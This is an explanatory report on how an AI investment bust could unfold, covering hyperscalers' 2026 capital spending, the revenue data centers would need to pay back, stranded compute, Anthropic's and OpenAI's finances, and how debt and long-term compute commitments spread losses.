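# An AI investment bust and the computing power it would leave stranded

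## What would an AI investment bust be?

An AI investment bust would be a sharp and lasting fall in the money that companies and investors put into artificial intelligence, above all into the data centers that train and run AI models. No such fall had happened by early December 2026, and the largest spenders had just told shareholders to expect higher spending in 2027. But the sums are very large, most of the revenue meant to repay them has yet to be earned, and growth in computing power ("compute") has driven much of the recent progress in AI. A bust could therefore affect many more people than the investors who lost money.

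### Who pays whom

Users pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot or, if they are companies building AI into their own software, a price per million tokens (a token is roughly one word). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces these payments first to developers, the companies that train AI models, whose largest costs are skilled staff and compute. Several of the best-known developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, owned no large data centers at the start of 2026 and rented compute, either by the hour for each chip or under long contracts for a committed sum.

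The companies that rent out computing power for AI are mostly hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet's Google together hold 65% of the world's cloud market. Meta builds on a similar scale but mainly for its own apps, and people often count Oracle as a hyperscaler too. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. All of these companies buy chips, many of them designed by Nvidia and manufactured in Asia, and build or lease the data centers that house them.

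Lenders and shareholders supply much of the money at every link in the chain. Even Alphabet needed them in the third quarter of 2026. Its capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) came to 121% of the cash its business brought in, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Companies along the chain also own pieces of one another. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Some of a cloud company's revenue may therefore have started as money it invested in its customers.

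Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training builds a model. Experiments test research ideas, usually at a smaller scale, before a developer commits to a full training run. Inference runs the finished model for users and is the only one of the three that earns money directly. A developer without profits pays for training and experiments with investors' money, in the hope of later sales.

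The stock of compute is everything already installed, and the flow is what companies add in a year through capital spending. A cut in the flow slows the growth of the stock long before it shrinks the stock. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that it had added a gigawatt of data center capacity (about the output of a large nuclear reactor) in three months and would roughly double its total capacity in two years. Suppose it went from 100 units to 200 by adding 50 a year, then halved its building. It would add 25 units in the third year, so its stock would still grow by an eighth, before allowing for chips that wear out.

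### The size of the build-out

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending plans that the four largest spenders gave with their October results. The total is $720–740 billion, slightly less than in July, so headlines that put it above $740 billion are a little high.

| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
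| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The total is approximate. Microsoft's $170 billion covers its fiscal year, from July 2026 to June 2027, according to TMTPost's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*, a Chinese report on the company's October call. Meta's figure includes principal payments on some of its leases (Meta, 2026). Amazon's figure covers warehouses as well as computers; its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. On the other hand, the total omits spending by other companies. Adding SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, brings it to as much as $828 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

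The same four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, based on Fitzgerald's remark that their $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 equals 84% of that year's total. Chang (2026) similarly estimates in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that spending has nearly tripled. US output is a little over $30 trillion a year, so the four companies' plans equal between 2% and 2.5% of it, up from less than 1% in 2024. This ratio gives a sense of scale but doesn't measure what the boom adds to the US economy, because some of the data centers are abroad and, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, national accounts subtract imports, which make up a large share of AI hardware.

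For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars from the four is likely.

### Four events under one word

An AI bust can mean that share prices fall, lenders pull back, expected customers don't come, or companies stop building. These are separate events, and some of them happened alone in the autumn of 2026.

Companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion of market value on October 30, partly over AI spending and partly because the chipmaker Intel gave a poor forecast. Alphabet had already lost nearly $500 billion after its results, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reported. Investors had marked down Alphabet's future profits even though its AI customers were buying more than ever. Google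 Cloud's revenue had just risen 103% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Alphabet kept its spending plan unchanged.

In a credit squeeze, by contrast, lenders and investors stop funding AI projects, or charge much more, regardless of demand for AI. In the same autumn, lenders grew wary of AI borrowers while rents for AI chips rose, which would be unlikely if customers were lacking. A squeeze does the most harm to neoclouds and independent developers, which depend on outside funding. It can also look like a lack of customers. If a developer cannot raise its next round of funding and cancels a contract, its cloud company loses a customer, even though the people using the developer's models may want them as much as before.

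Microsoft's accounts show that in July its customers had signed contracts for $678 billion of future services, 84% more than a year before. Without OpenAI the increase was 25%, so OpenAI's commitments made up at least two thirds of the year's growth. OpenAI's ability to honor them depends partly on its investors. However, customers other than developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) accounted for all of the growth in the latest quarter and nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue for the year.

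In a demand shortfall, customers pay for less AI than the owners built their data centers to supply. Revenue already trails what the data centers will eventually need, and in a shortfall sales would not grow fast enough to close the gap. This could happen even while credit is plentiful. Customers who fear a shortage may order twice and cancel later, and efficiency gains can also cause a shortfall. Microsoft quadrupled the work its systems get through for its Copilot assistant in the first half of 2026, and Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If usage grows more slowly than efficiency, chips go idle even if no users leave. Cheaper AI may attract enough new usage to fill them again, and the record so far favors that view. A shortfall would not necessarily stop construction, because a rich company may keep adding capacity for fear of losing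 customers to a rival.

The last event, a cut in capital spending, happened on a very small scale in October. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, while its cloud business, Azure, had grown 48% in a year. Its shares closed 0.2% lower the next day. A large cut would be slow to carry out, because companies sign for equipment and buildings years ahead. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mostly leases that had not yet begun.

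### Is AI in a bubble already?

Economists have the most tools for studying the first of these events. They call an asset's price a bubble when it exceeds what the asset's future earnings can justify and buyers hold on mainly because they expect to sell at a higher price. In symbols, P = F + B, where P is the price, F is the fundamental value and B is the bubble component. Only P can be observed, so measuring B requires an estimate of F.

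In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) review the available tests and combine them into a five-part scheme. An analyst first establishes how far a company depends on AI, then estimates its fundamental value, tests its share price for explosive growth, measures the hype around it, and checks whether its data centers can pay for themselves. No single step is enough. Estimates of value vary widely with the profit margin the analyst assumes for ten years from now. Statistical tests can pick out prices that grow at an ever faster rate, as economists have shown with the Nasdaq run-up of the 1990s, but the profits of a young industry may grow that way too. Hype may reflect real news arriving quickly. The payback calculation depends on how long chips last and how busy they will be, and nobody has reliable figures for these. The tests also share an older problem, which the economist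 Eugene Fama stressed: a test of whether a price is right is also a test of the analyst's theory of the right price.

Wang and Chen describe these tests but do not run them. Their assessment, as of May 2026, is an informed judgment based on company results, surveys and earlier research, not a measurement. They see "localized bubble dynamics" within a real technological revolution. The large chip and cloud companies have high revenues and margins to support their prices. The private developers of frontier models, application companies with thin profits and speculative data center projects look much more exposed. These exposed companies also most need outside funding, which would affect how a bust unfolds. The assessment does not help predict when a bust would come, because a market can look like a bubble for years, or earnings can grow until the price is reasonable.

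### Three kinds of stranded compute

Of the five parts, the payback test bears most directly on the hardware. Compute is stranded when chips, buildings or power connections cannot earn back what they cost. In Wang and Chen's simplified version, a year's AI revenue must be at least

capital spending ÷ useful life + running cost + cost of capital × capital invested.

Useful life is the number of years the owner expects the equipment to earn money. Running cost includes electricity, cooling, repair and staff. In an invented example, a chip and its share of the building cost $50,000 and last five years, so they cost $10,000 a year. Running the chip costs another $5,000 a year, and investors want a 10% annual return on the $50,000, which adds $5,000. The chip must bring in $20,000 a year to cover all three.

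Suppose that demand weakens and the chip brings in only $12,000 a year. The owner will never earn back the $50,000 purchase price, but that is a sunk cost, already spent whether or not the chip runs. The owner should still keep the chip on, because it brings in $7,000 a year more than it costs to run. This is the first kind of stranded compute, a working chip whose rent does not cover its full cost. A credit squeeze can also produce it. If the owner has to refinance at 16%, the chip must earn $23,000 a year. A chip that earns $21,000 then goes from profit to loss with the same customers, though it is still worth running.

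Chips that have arrived but have no power are a different problem, because they may have eager customers and still earn nothing while they age. Some delay is normal, and over the year to June 2026 Microsoft nearly halved the time between a chip's delivery and its first use in its largest regions. Long waits come from queues for grid connections, local permits or unfinished cooling. Aging matters because chips and other short-lived equipment make up about two thirds of Microsoft's capital spending and about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure. Alphabet expects servers to last six years and data centers seven to forty.

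The third kind is the unfinished site, which needs more money before it can compute anything. A completed hall could at least be kept until chips got cheaper. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of two states' projects and to lease them, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. If lenders withdrew from projects like these, the computing power lost would be capacity not yet built.

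People disagree about how useful a finished AI data center would be to a new owner. In Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School argues that sites built for training make poor substitutes for ordinary data centers, because their specialized chips do little else well and many sites are near cheap power but far from users. One reader replied that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT needed some 530 milliseconds to produce its first word. The reply seems right about inference, since the distance hardly matters for most uses of a chatbot, but Greenstein's point holds better for storage and other ordinary cloud work.

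### Two answers

The same article contains both answers people give about what a bust would do to AI itself. The first is that a bust would limit what AI can do. Investors who want a conventional return would stop paying for new compute, and without it developers could not train the larger models they had planned. Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, would move later, since almost none of the forecasts allow for a slump.

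Under the second answer, a bust mainly changes the price and ownership of existing hardware. The chips keep running as long as someone can cover their operating costs. Companies that have money and still believe in AI buy compute at "cents on the dollar", and their research might even speed up.

The second answer depends on buyers having cash, but the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capital spending in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the last quarter of that period, only Microsoft had any left. The second answer also depends on existing chips staying useful for long enough to matter. The first answer assumes that better models need ever more new compute, and that better methods cannot make up for much of what a bust would take away.

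## How much revenue would the data centers need to earn?

Analysts have also applied the payback test for a single chip to the whole industry, and they mostly find that AI revenue will fall trillions of dollars short. Their results depend most on assumptions about how long the chips last and how fast sales grow.

### Gartner's estimate

On October 14, 2026, the research firm Gartner (2026) calculated that the owners of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn 12% a year on the money invested. Gartner treats 12% as the hurdle rate, the lowest return that would persuade investors to fund a project. Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* that Gartner forecasts at most $3.6 trillion of revenue that it can attribute to AI data centers, which is at least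 $4.9 trillion less than the owners need.

If companies keep spending at the present pace, more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure could be exposed to write-downs by the end of 2030. A write-down is an accounting entry recording that an asset will not earn back its cost. The $3.5 trillion is the value at risk, and Gartner does not predict that companies will write off all of it. *AI infrastructure spending* (Dina, 2026) reports that the sum at risk passes $4 trillion through 2032, and that Gartner expects the 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest, which leaves open the possibility that the data centers will pay off late.

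These figures rest on a forecast that spending will total $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, with nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion in the four years after (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). Spending forecasts change quickly, and revenue is probably no easier to forecast. Gartner raised its figure for 2030 spending on data center systems from $1.36 trillion to $2.16 trillion in a single quarterly update, according to Software Strategies Blog.

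It is also hard to tell how much of the revenue Gartner expects the owners to receive. Hong gives a total of $4.4 trillion for AI software, services and consumer products, and adds that companies will book at most 30% of it against the infrastructure. That is about $1.3 trillion, far less than $3.6 trillion. Perhaps the $3.6 trillion covers all sales that depend on the data centers, and the $1.3 trillion covers only sales by the owners. In that case the owners' shortfall could be even worse than the headline figure, unless the $1.3 trillion leaves out the rent that developers pay them.

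Gartner's figures for rented computing power seem to leave out a good deal of rent because they cover a category much narrower than the market for renting AI chips. In August, Gartner (2026) put worldwide spending on "AI-optimized" cloud infrastructure at $42 billion for 2026 and forecast $174 billion for 2030. It concludes that this market will grow too slowly for most providers to recover their investment before newer chips replace the current ones. Yet Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic alone spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments. At that rate, it would spend $20 billion a year, nearly half of Gartner's world total for 2026, before counting its long-term contracts.

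### What $100 billion has to bring in

A small example shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose a company spends $60 billion on chips and $40 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 15 years, and its investors want 12% a year. The sum works like a mortgage. The company pays the money back in equal yearly amounts, and each payment covers the return on whatever it still owes plus part of the original sum. For an investment I, a return r and a life of n years, the yearly amount is

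I × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

If the chips last five years, they must bring in 60 × 0.12 ÷ (1 − 1.12^−5), or $16.6 billion a year. The buildings and power equipment need another $5.9 billion. The project must therefore earn about $22.5 billion a year on top of its running costs. If the chips last only three years, they need $25.0 billion a year and the whole project needs $30.9 billion. (The simpler formula that Wang and Chen use would give $26.7 billion for the five-year case, because it charges the full return every year, even on money that the owner has already recovered.)

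The four largest spenders plan to spend a combined total of about $730 billion in 2026, taking the midpoint of their range. If they split it between chips and buildings in the same way, that year's spending would have to earn the following sums.

| Life of the chips | Needed per year for each $100 billion | Needed per year for $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $30.9 billion | $225 billion |
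| 4 years | $25.6 billion | $187 billion |
| 5 years | $22.5 billion | $164 billion |
| 6 years | $20.5 billion | $149 billion |

These sums are for a single year's spending. If the companies spent $730 billion every year for five years and the chips lasted that long, the companies would need about $820 billion in annual revenue by the fifth year, before counting running costs.

The other assumptions matter less. If the buildings last 25 years rather than 15, the $100 billion project needs only $0.8 billion less revenue a year. If investors ask for a 16% return rather than 12%, as they might in a credit squeeze, it needs $3.0 billion more. Cutting the life of the chips from five years to three adds $8.3 billion. Alphabet assumes a six-year life for servers in its accounts, but nobody has yet run large numbers of the newest chips for that long.

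The example also assumes that a chip earns the same amount every year, although old chips usually earn less than new ones. If the chips' income falls by a fifth each year, five-year chips must bring in $23.6 billion in their first year instead of $16.6 billion, so their owner needs strong demand early.

By the same arithmetic, Gartner's $8.5 trillion seems too strict a target. It is $1 trillion more than all the spending from 2025 through 2030, so owners would seemingly have to recover even their 2030 chip spending by the end of that year. Suppose they spend $0.5 trillion in 2025, $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.5 trillion in each of the next four years, and that equipment starts earning halfway through the year they buy it. With five-year chips, they would need to earn about $4.3 trillion above running costs by the end of 2030 to be on course for a 12% return. With three-year chips, they would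 need about $5.1 trillion.

Electricity, staff and repairs would add about $1.9 trillion if they cost a tenth of the purchase price each year, as in the invented chip example, bringing the five-year total to $6.2 trillion. That is still far above Gartner's forecast of $3.6 trillion, but the gap is about half as large. The rest of the owners' money would be in equipment with years of use left. Whether that equipment paid off would depend on its customers after 2030, so a forecast of revenue through 2030 is a poor guide to whether owners will have to write it down.

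### What developers and clouds earn

Anthropic and OpenAI earn nearly all their revenue from AI, so their sales are the clearest sign of what users will pay. Anthropic's accounts are public because it filed to sell shares to the public. In November, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed a price of $70 to $78 for each of about 801 million new shares, which would raise roughly $56–63 billion. OpenAI's figures come from what it told investors, as reported by news outlets including The Straits Times in *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

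| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter of 2026 | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about five times as much as a year earlier. Most of Anthropic's growth came from businesses. At the end of September it had 11,900 customers paying at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 twelve months before (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). OpenAI's business sales doubled in the quarter and now make up about half of its revenue.

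The two revenue figures aren't quite comparable. When a customer buys Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Bloomberg, explains. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) likewise argues that this practice inflates Anthropic's headline revenue compared with competitors that count only their share.

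The hyperscalers' cloud units are larger, but their revenue also includes ordinary computing and storage. Google Cloud's revenue was $15.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and Alphabet reported 103% growth a year later, which implies about $31 billion a quarter. Google Cloud's and Azure's revenue both include rent from developers, so adding either to the developers' own sales would count some money twice.

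Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue of $27 billion a quarter is $108 billion a year. The four largest spenders need to earn $164 billion a year above running costs from their 2026 spending alone if chips last five years. Only part of what users pay the developers reaches the companies that supply their computing power. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion revenue on compute, a little under half. The clouds have many other AI customers, and some of their spending has nothing to do with AI, but these figures make it plausible that 2026's new data centers need far more revenue than users are paying now.

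### Cash losses and accounting losses

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly all of it from convertible notes, a kind of debt that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the notes became worth more, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for Anthropic even though it paid out no cash. In the same six months, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, and the company spent only $482 million on long-lived assets.

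Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter again came from the notes, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company also made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Operating profit or loss measures the results of the business before interest and changes in the value of notes. The operating loss included a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations, which used no cash in the quarter. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The $5.0 billion for short-term compute was an ordinary operating expense, and Anthropic pays much more for such compute than for compute under its multi-year contracts.

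OpenAI needs more outside money to cover its losses. Its $10.9 billion loss for the third quarter leaves out $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Stock pay dilutes other shareholders but uses no cash, so leaving it out brings the loss closer to the cash OpenAI needs. The two still differ because a company may pay its bills before or after it records them. The loss grew by $0.8 billion from the second quarter to the third, but fell from $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. For 2025, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's operating loss at $20.9 billion and its net loss at $60.4 billion. The difference comes largely from the same kind of revaluation that distorts Anthropic's accounts.

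The timing is reversed for the companies that own the data centers, which pay for a chip at once but record its cost over several years as depreciation. They can therefore report healthy profits while spending large amounts of cash, as Alphabet did in the third quarter. If the chips then earn too little, the company writes them down and reports a large loss on money it spent long before. A write-down may frighten lenders and shareholders, but it uses no more cash and doesn't stop the chips from working.

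### The sceptics and the growth since 2025

Harris Kupperman, who runs the hedge fund Praetorian Capital, made an early version of the sceptics' case in August 2025. He took the roughly $400 billion that companies were spending on AI data centers that year, assumed a life of ten years and got $40 billion of annual depreciation. He estimated the revenue from those data centers at only $15–20 billion. He reckoned that if a quarter of revenue was left after other costs, the owners needed $160 billion a year to break even. People in the data center business then told him that much of the equipment would not last ten years, and he raised his estimate to between $320 billion and $480 billion. As in the $100 billion example, changing the assumed useful life doubled or tripled the revenue needed.

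His margin was arguably too low, because it implies that running costs take up three quarters of sales. That seems far too much for a business whose largest cost is hardware. If running costs took up only a quarter of sales, covering $40 billion of depreciation would take about $53 billion of revenue.

Revenue has also grown much faster than Kupperman allowed for. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026 alone fell within his range for the yearly revenue of the 2025 data centers. But spending has grown too, and at $730 billion his first method gives annual depreciation of $73 billion and a break-even revenue of $292 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined pace of $108 billion a year covers more than a third of that, up from about a ninth in his 2025 figures, but the shortfall in dollars has grown from about $140 billion to more than $180 billion. The comparison is loose, since his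 estimate was not limited to two companies, but it shows how both sides can claim that events have favored them.

*AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) reports that the consultancy Bain has since estimated that companies may be spending $1.5 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by 2031. To cover the cost, customers would have to buy more than $6 trillion of AI services a year, or four dollars for every dollar of capital spending. This is much more than the data centers' owners would need to cover their own costs, because the companies between the data center and the final customer also need to make money.

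Much therefore depends on whether revenue keeps growing. If Anthropic and OpenAI only doubled their sales each year from now on, after fivefold growth in the past year, they would together take in roughly $3 trillion through 2030. That is nearly as much as the $3.6 trillion that Gartner allows for the entire industry, so Gartner's ceiling implies that growth will slow sharply and soon. It could well do so, because doubling each year would bring the two companies' sales to about $1.7 trillion a year by the autumn of 2030. That is more than 5% of current US output, and few industries have ever become that large.

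Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the cost of the compute it has committed to buy. Its revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks the main open question is whether this slowdown means that demand for its coding tool, Claude Code, is nearing saturation. In October, OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. But OpenAI's sales grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, so Anthropic's growth may have slowed partly because it lost business to OpenAI.

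### What the sums leave out

Some of the return on AI spending never appears as AI revenue. Meta, which builds mainly for its own apps, accounts for almost a fifth of the four companies' planned spending. If its chips last five years and it needs a 12% return, its roughly $140 billion must bring in about $31.5 billion a year above running costs. Meta could earn that through better-targeted advertisements or longer visits to Instagram, and a count of AI product sales would miss nearly all of it. Google's search business gains in the same way.

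These gains are hard to measure because nobody can observe what the advertising business would have earned without the new chips. Some of the spending may also be defensive. If Google improves search with AI to keep users from leaving for ChatGPT, the chips protect existing revenue and may never produce measurable growth. Even so, leaving these gains out makes the shortfall look larger than it is, especially for companies with large businesses of their own. It makes much less difference for neoclouds, which make their money by renting out computing power.

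Falling prices complicate any forecast that starts from usage. Price cuts and contract discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Nolan. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts reduced the growth it would otherwise have had by about a tenth. OpenAI has cut prices aggressively too. If the price of a token halves, customers have to buy twice as many to keep revenue level.

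A lower price per token does not always hurt the chip's owner, though. If better software lets the same chip produce twice as many tokens an hour, a developer can halve its price per token and still pay the same rent, provided that usage doubles. The owner does lose when competition between developers leaves them unable to afford the rent. Forecast token sales can therefore rise while forecast chip income falls, or the reverse, and a payback calculation needs the forecast of chip income.

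Adding up AI companies' revenue can count the same money twice, which makes the industry look healthier than it is. If a user pays a developer $100 and the developer pays $48 of it to a cloud company, the two companies report $148 of revenue, although the user paid only $100. Including chip makers' sales can count some of the money a third time. An analyst can avoid the problem by counting only what final customers pay, which measures demand for AI, or only what data center owners receive, which determines whether they can repay their lenders. The owners' total currently includes a good deal of investors' money.

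OpenAI's 2025 accounts show how large that part can be. The company had $13.1 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, and Cape Fear Advisors estimates that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. On that estimate, Microsoft received around $16–17 billion. Even if OpenAI had paid Microsoft all of its revenue, investors would have had to supply the other $3–4 billion. They supplied more than that, because OpenAI also had to pay staff and other suppliers.

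## How would a bust unfold?

AI data centers can earn less than they cost for years without a bust, as long as investors keep covering the shortfall. Trouble starts when investors are no longer willing to cover all of it. How far the trouble spreads depends on how they supplied the money, such as through loans or shares, and on who has promised to pay whom.

### Who supplies the money, and who loses first

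Companies pay for AI data centers in five main ways and often combine several on one site.

| Source of money | What repays it | Who loses first | Who loses next |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own cash | Nothing has to | Its shareholders | Nobody |
| Corporate bonds | Everything the company earns | Its shareholders | Its bondholders |
| Project loans and bonds | One tenant's rent for one site | The site's owners | The site's lenders |
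| Loans secured on chips | Rent from the chips, or their resale | Shareholders of the company that bought them | Its unsecured lenders, then the chip lenders |
| Suppliers' investments in their customers | The customer's future sales | The supplier and the customer's other shareholders | The customer's lenders |

A hyperscaler that builds with its own cash can lose the money without causing further losses elsewhere, because it owes no lender. Corporate bonds are nearly as safe when the borrower is rich. Alphabet, for example, can repay its bondholders from search advertising as well as AI sales. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, reports that Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle sold more than $300 billion of bonds between the start of 2025 and July 2026. Weaker companies sell junk bonds, which pay more interest because rating agencies see a real risk of default. Neoclouds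 and data center builders had sold $37 billion of these for US sites by late October, more than four times the total for 2025, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026).

In project finance, a builder sets up a separate company that owns one data center, borrows most of the cost and repays it from the tenant's rent. The lenders need the builder to finish the site, since a tenant rarely owes full rent on a half-built one, and they need the tenant to keep paying. Sometimes the tenant takes on part of the risk. At its Louisiana site, Meta has initially committed to about $12 billion of rent and guaranteed part of the site's later value, up to a threshold of about $28 billion that declines over time. Including its own investment, Meta could lose as much as $46 billion there, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid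 AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

Neoclouds also borrow against their chips, which the lender can seize if the neocloud stops paying. Some of this money comes from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026) quotes Reuters on these funds' growing role in AI. The size of a chip loan depends on how much the lender thinks the chips would sell for. If a lender advances 80% of the price, a neocloud with $20 million of its own can buy $100 million of chips. At 60%, it can buy only $50 million. More cautious lenders can therefore halve a neocloud's growth even while its customers want more computing power.

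Suppliers also fund their customers. Nvidia has backed several companies that buy its chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes $42 billion of notes that Anthropic can use to pay rent on Broadcom chips. Interest of 9% a year is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash, so a debt left unpaid for five years would grow by more than half. If a customer fails, its supplier loses both the investment and the sales.

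### Promises to buy

Developers have also promised to buy compute for many years ahead. These promises don't count as ordinary debt, but lenders rely on them when they fund data centers.

The reported size of Anthropic's commitments grew quickly during the autumn. In late September, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) gave the first widely known figure, $518 billion. The total in the November 10 version of the prospectus was $900.9 billion, most of it for compute and related infrastructure, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). About $71 billion falls due in the twelve months to September 2027 and $452 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

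Some of Anthropic's commitments are firmer than others. Tully looked at seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum sums that Anthropic owes its three big cloud suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
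| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. But Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, and it can end a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale if a large project in West Virginia runs late. Its commitments are therefore firmer for data centers that already work than for those that still need money to finish.

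Anthropic's own customers have promised far less. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of future service, less than Anthropic took in during the second quarter alone. The company is trying to move large customers to multi-year contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans its purchases around a growth scenario that it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

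OpenAI has put off its share sale until 2027, so most of what is known about its commitments comes from its suppliers. Microsoft has contracts with OpenAI, and so does SB Energy, a data center builder controlled by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. SB Energy expects $430 billion of future revenue from signed contracts, mostly with OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that SB Energy has not completed any data centers and needs $174 billion of capital to deliver what it has sold. OpenAI spends more than it earns, so a lender to SB Energy is relying on OpenAI's investors as well as its customers for repayment.

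CoreWeave has the same problem at the next step in the chain. It leases data centers for 15 years or more and rents out the computing power inside them for shorter periods. In a downturn, companies with long-term payment obligations but only short-term income will be in trouble first.

### A bust that starts with customers

A bust could begin if companies find that AI saves them less than they hoped, or if they switch to much cheaper models. Investors worried about such a switch in July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong model priced well below the best American ones. Chip shares fell sharply.

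Developers would lose revenue within weeks because many customers pay by use. They would probably give up their short-term compute first. Short-term compute made up $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so the company could cut about half of that bill without changing its long-term contracts. The owners of the chips that developers gave up would have to find other customers, probably at lower prices.

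The long contracts would delay the rest of the damage for as long as the developer had cash. Anthropic had $132 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030, and judging by the third quarter's accounts, it spends about $18 billion a year on things other than compute. If it paid all of its commitments in cash and its sales stayed at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, it would run out of money some time in 2030. If its sales halved at once, it would run out in 2029.

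Long before then, investors would notice the shrinking reserves, and the developer would ask its suppliers for easier terms. A cloud company might well agree, since a bankrupt customer would pay even less. The cloud company would then expect less revenue than it had planned for and order fewer chips. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is about 19% of the total that Amazon's cloud customers have contracted to spend.

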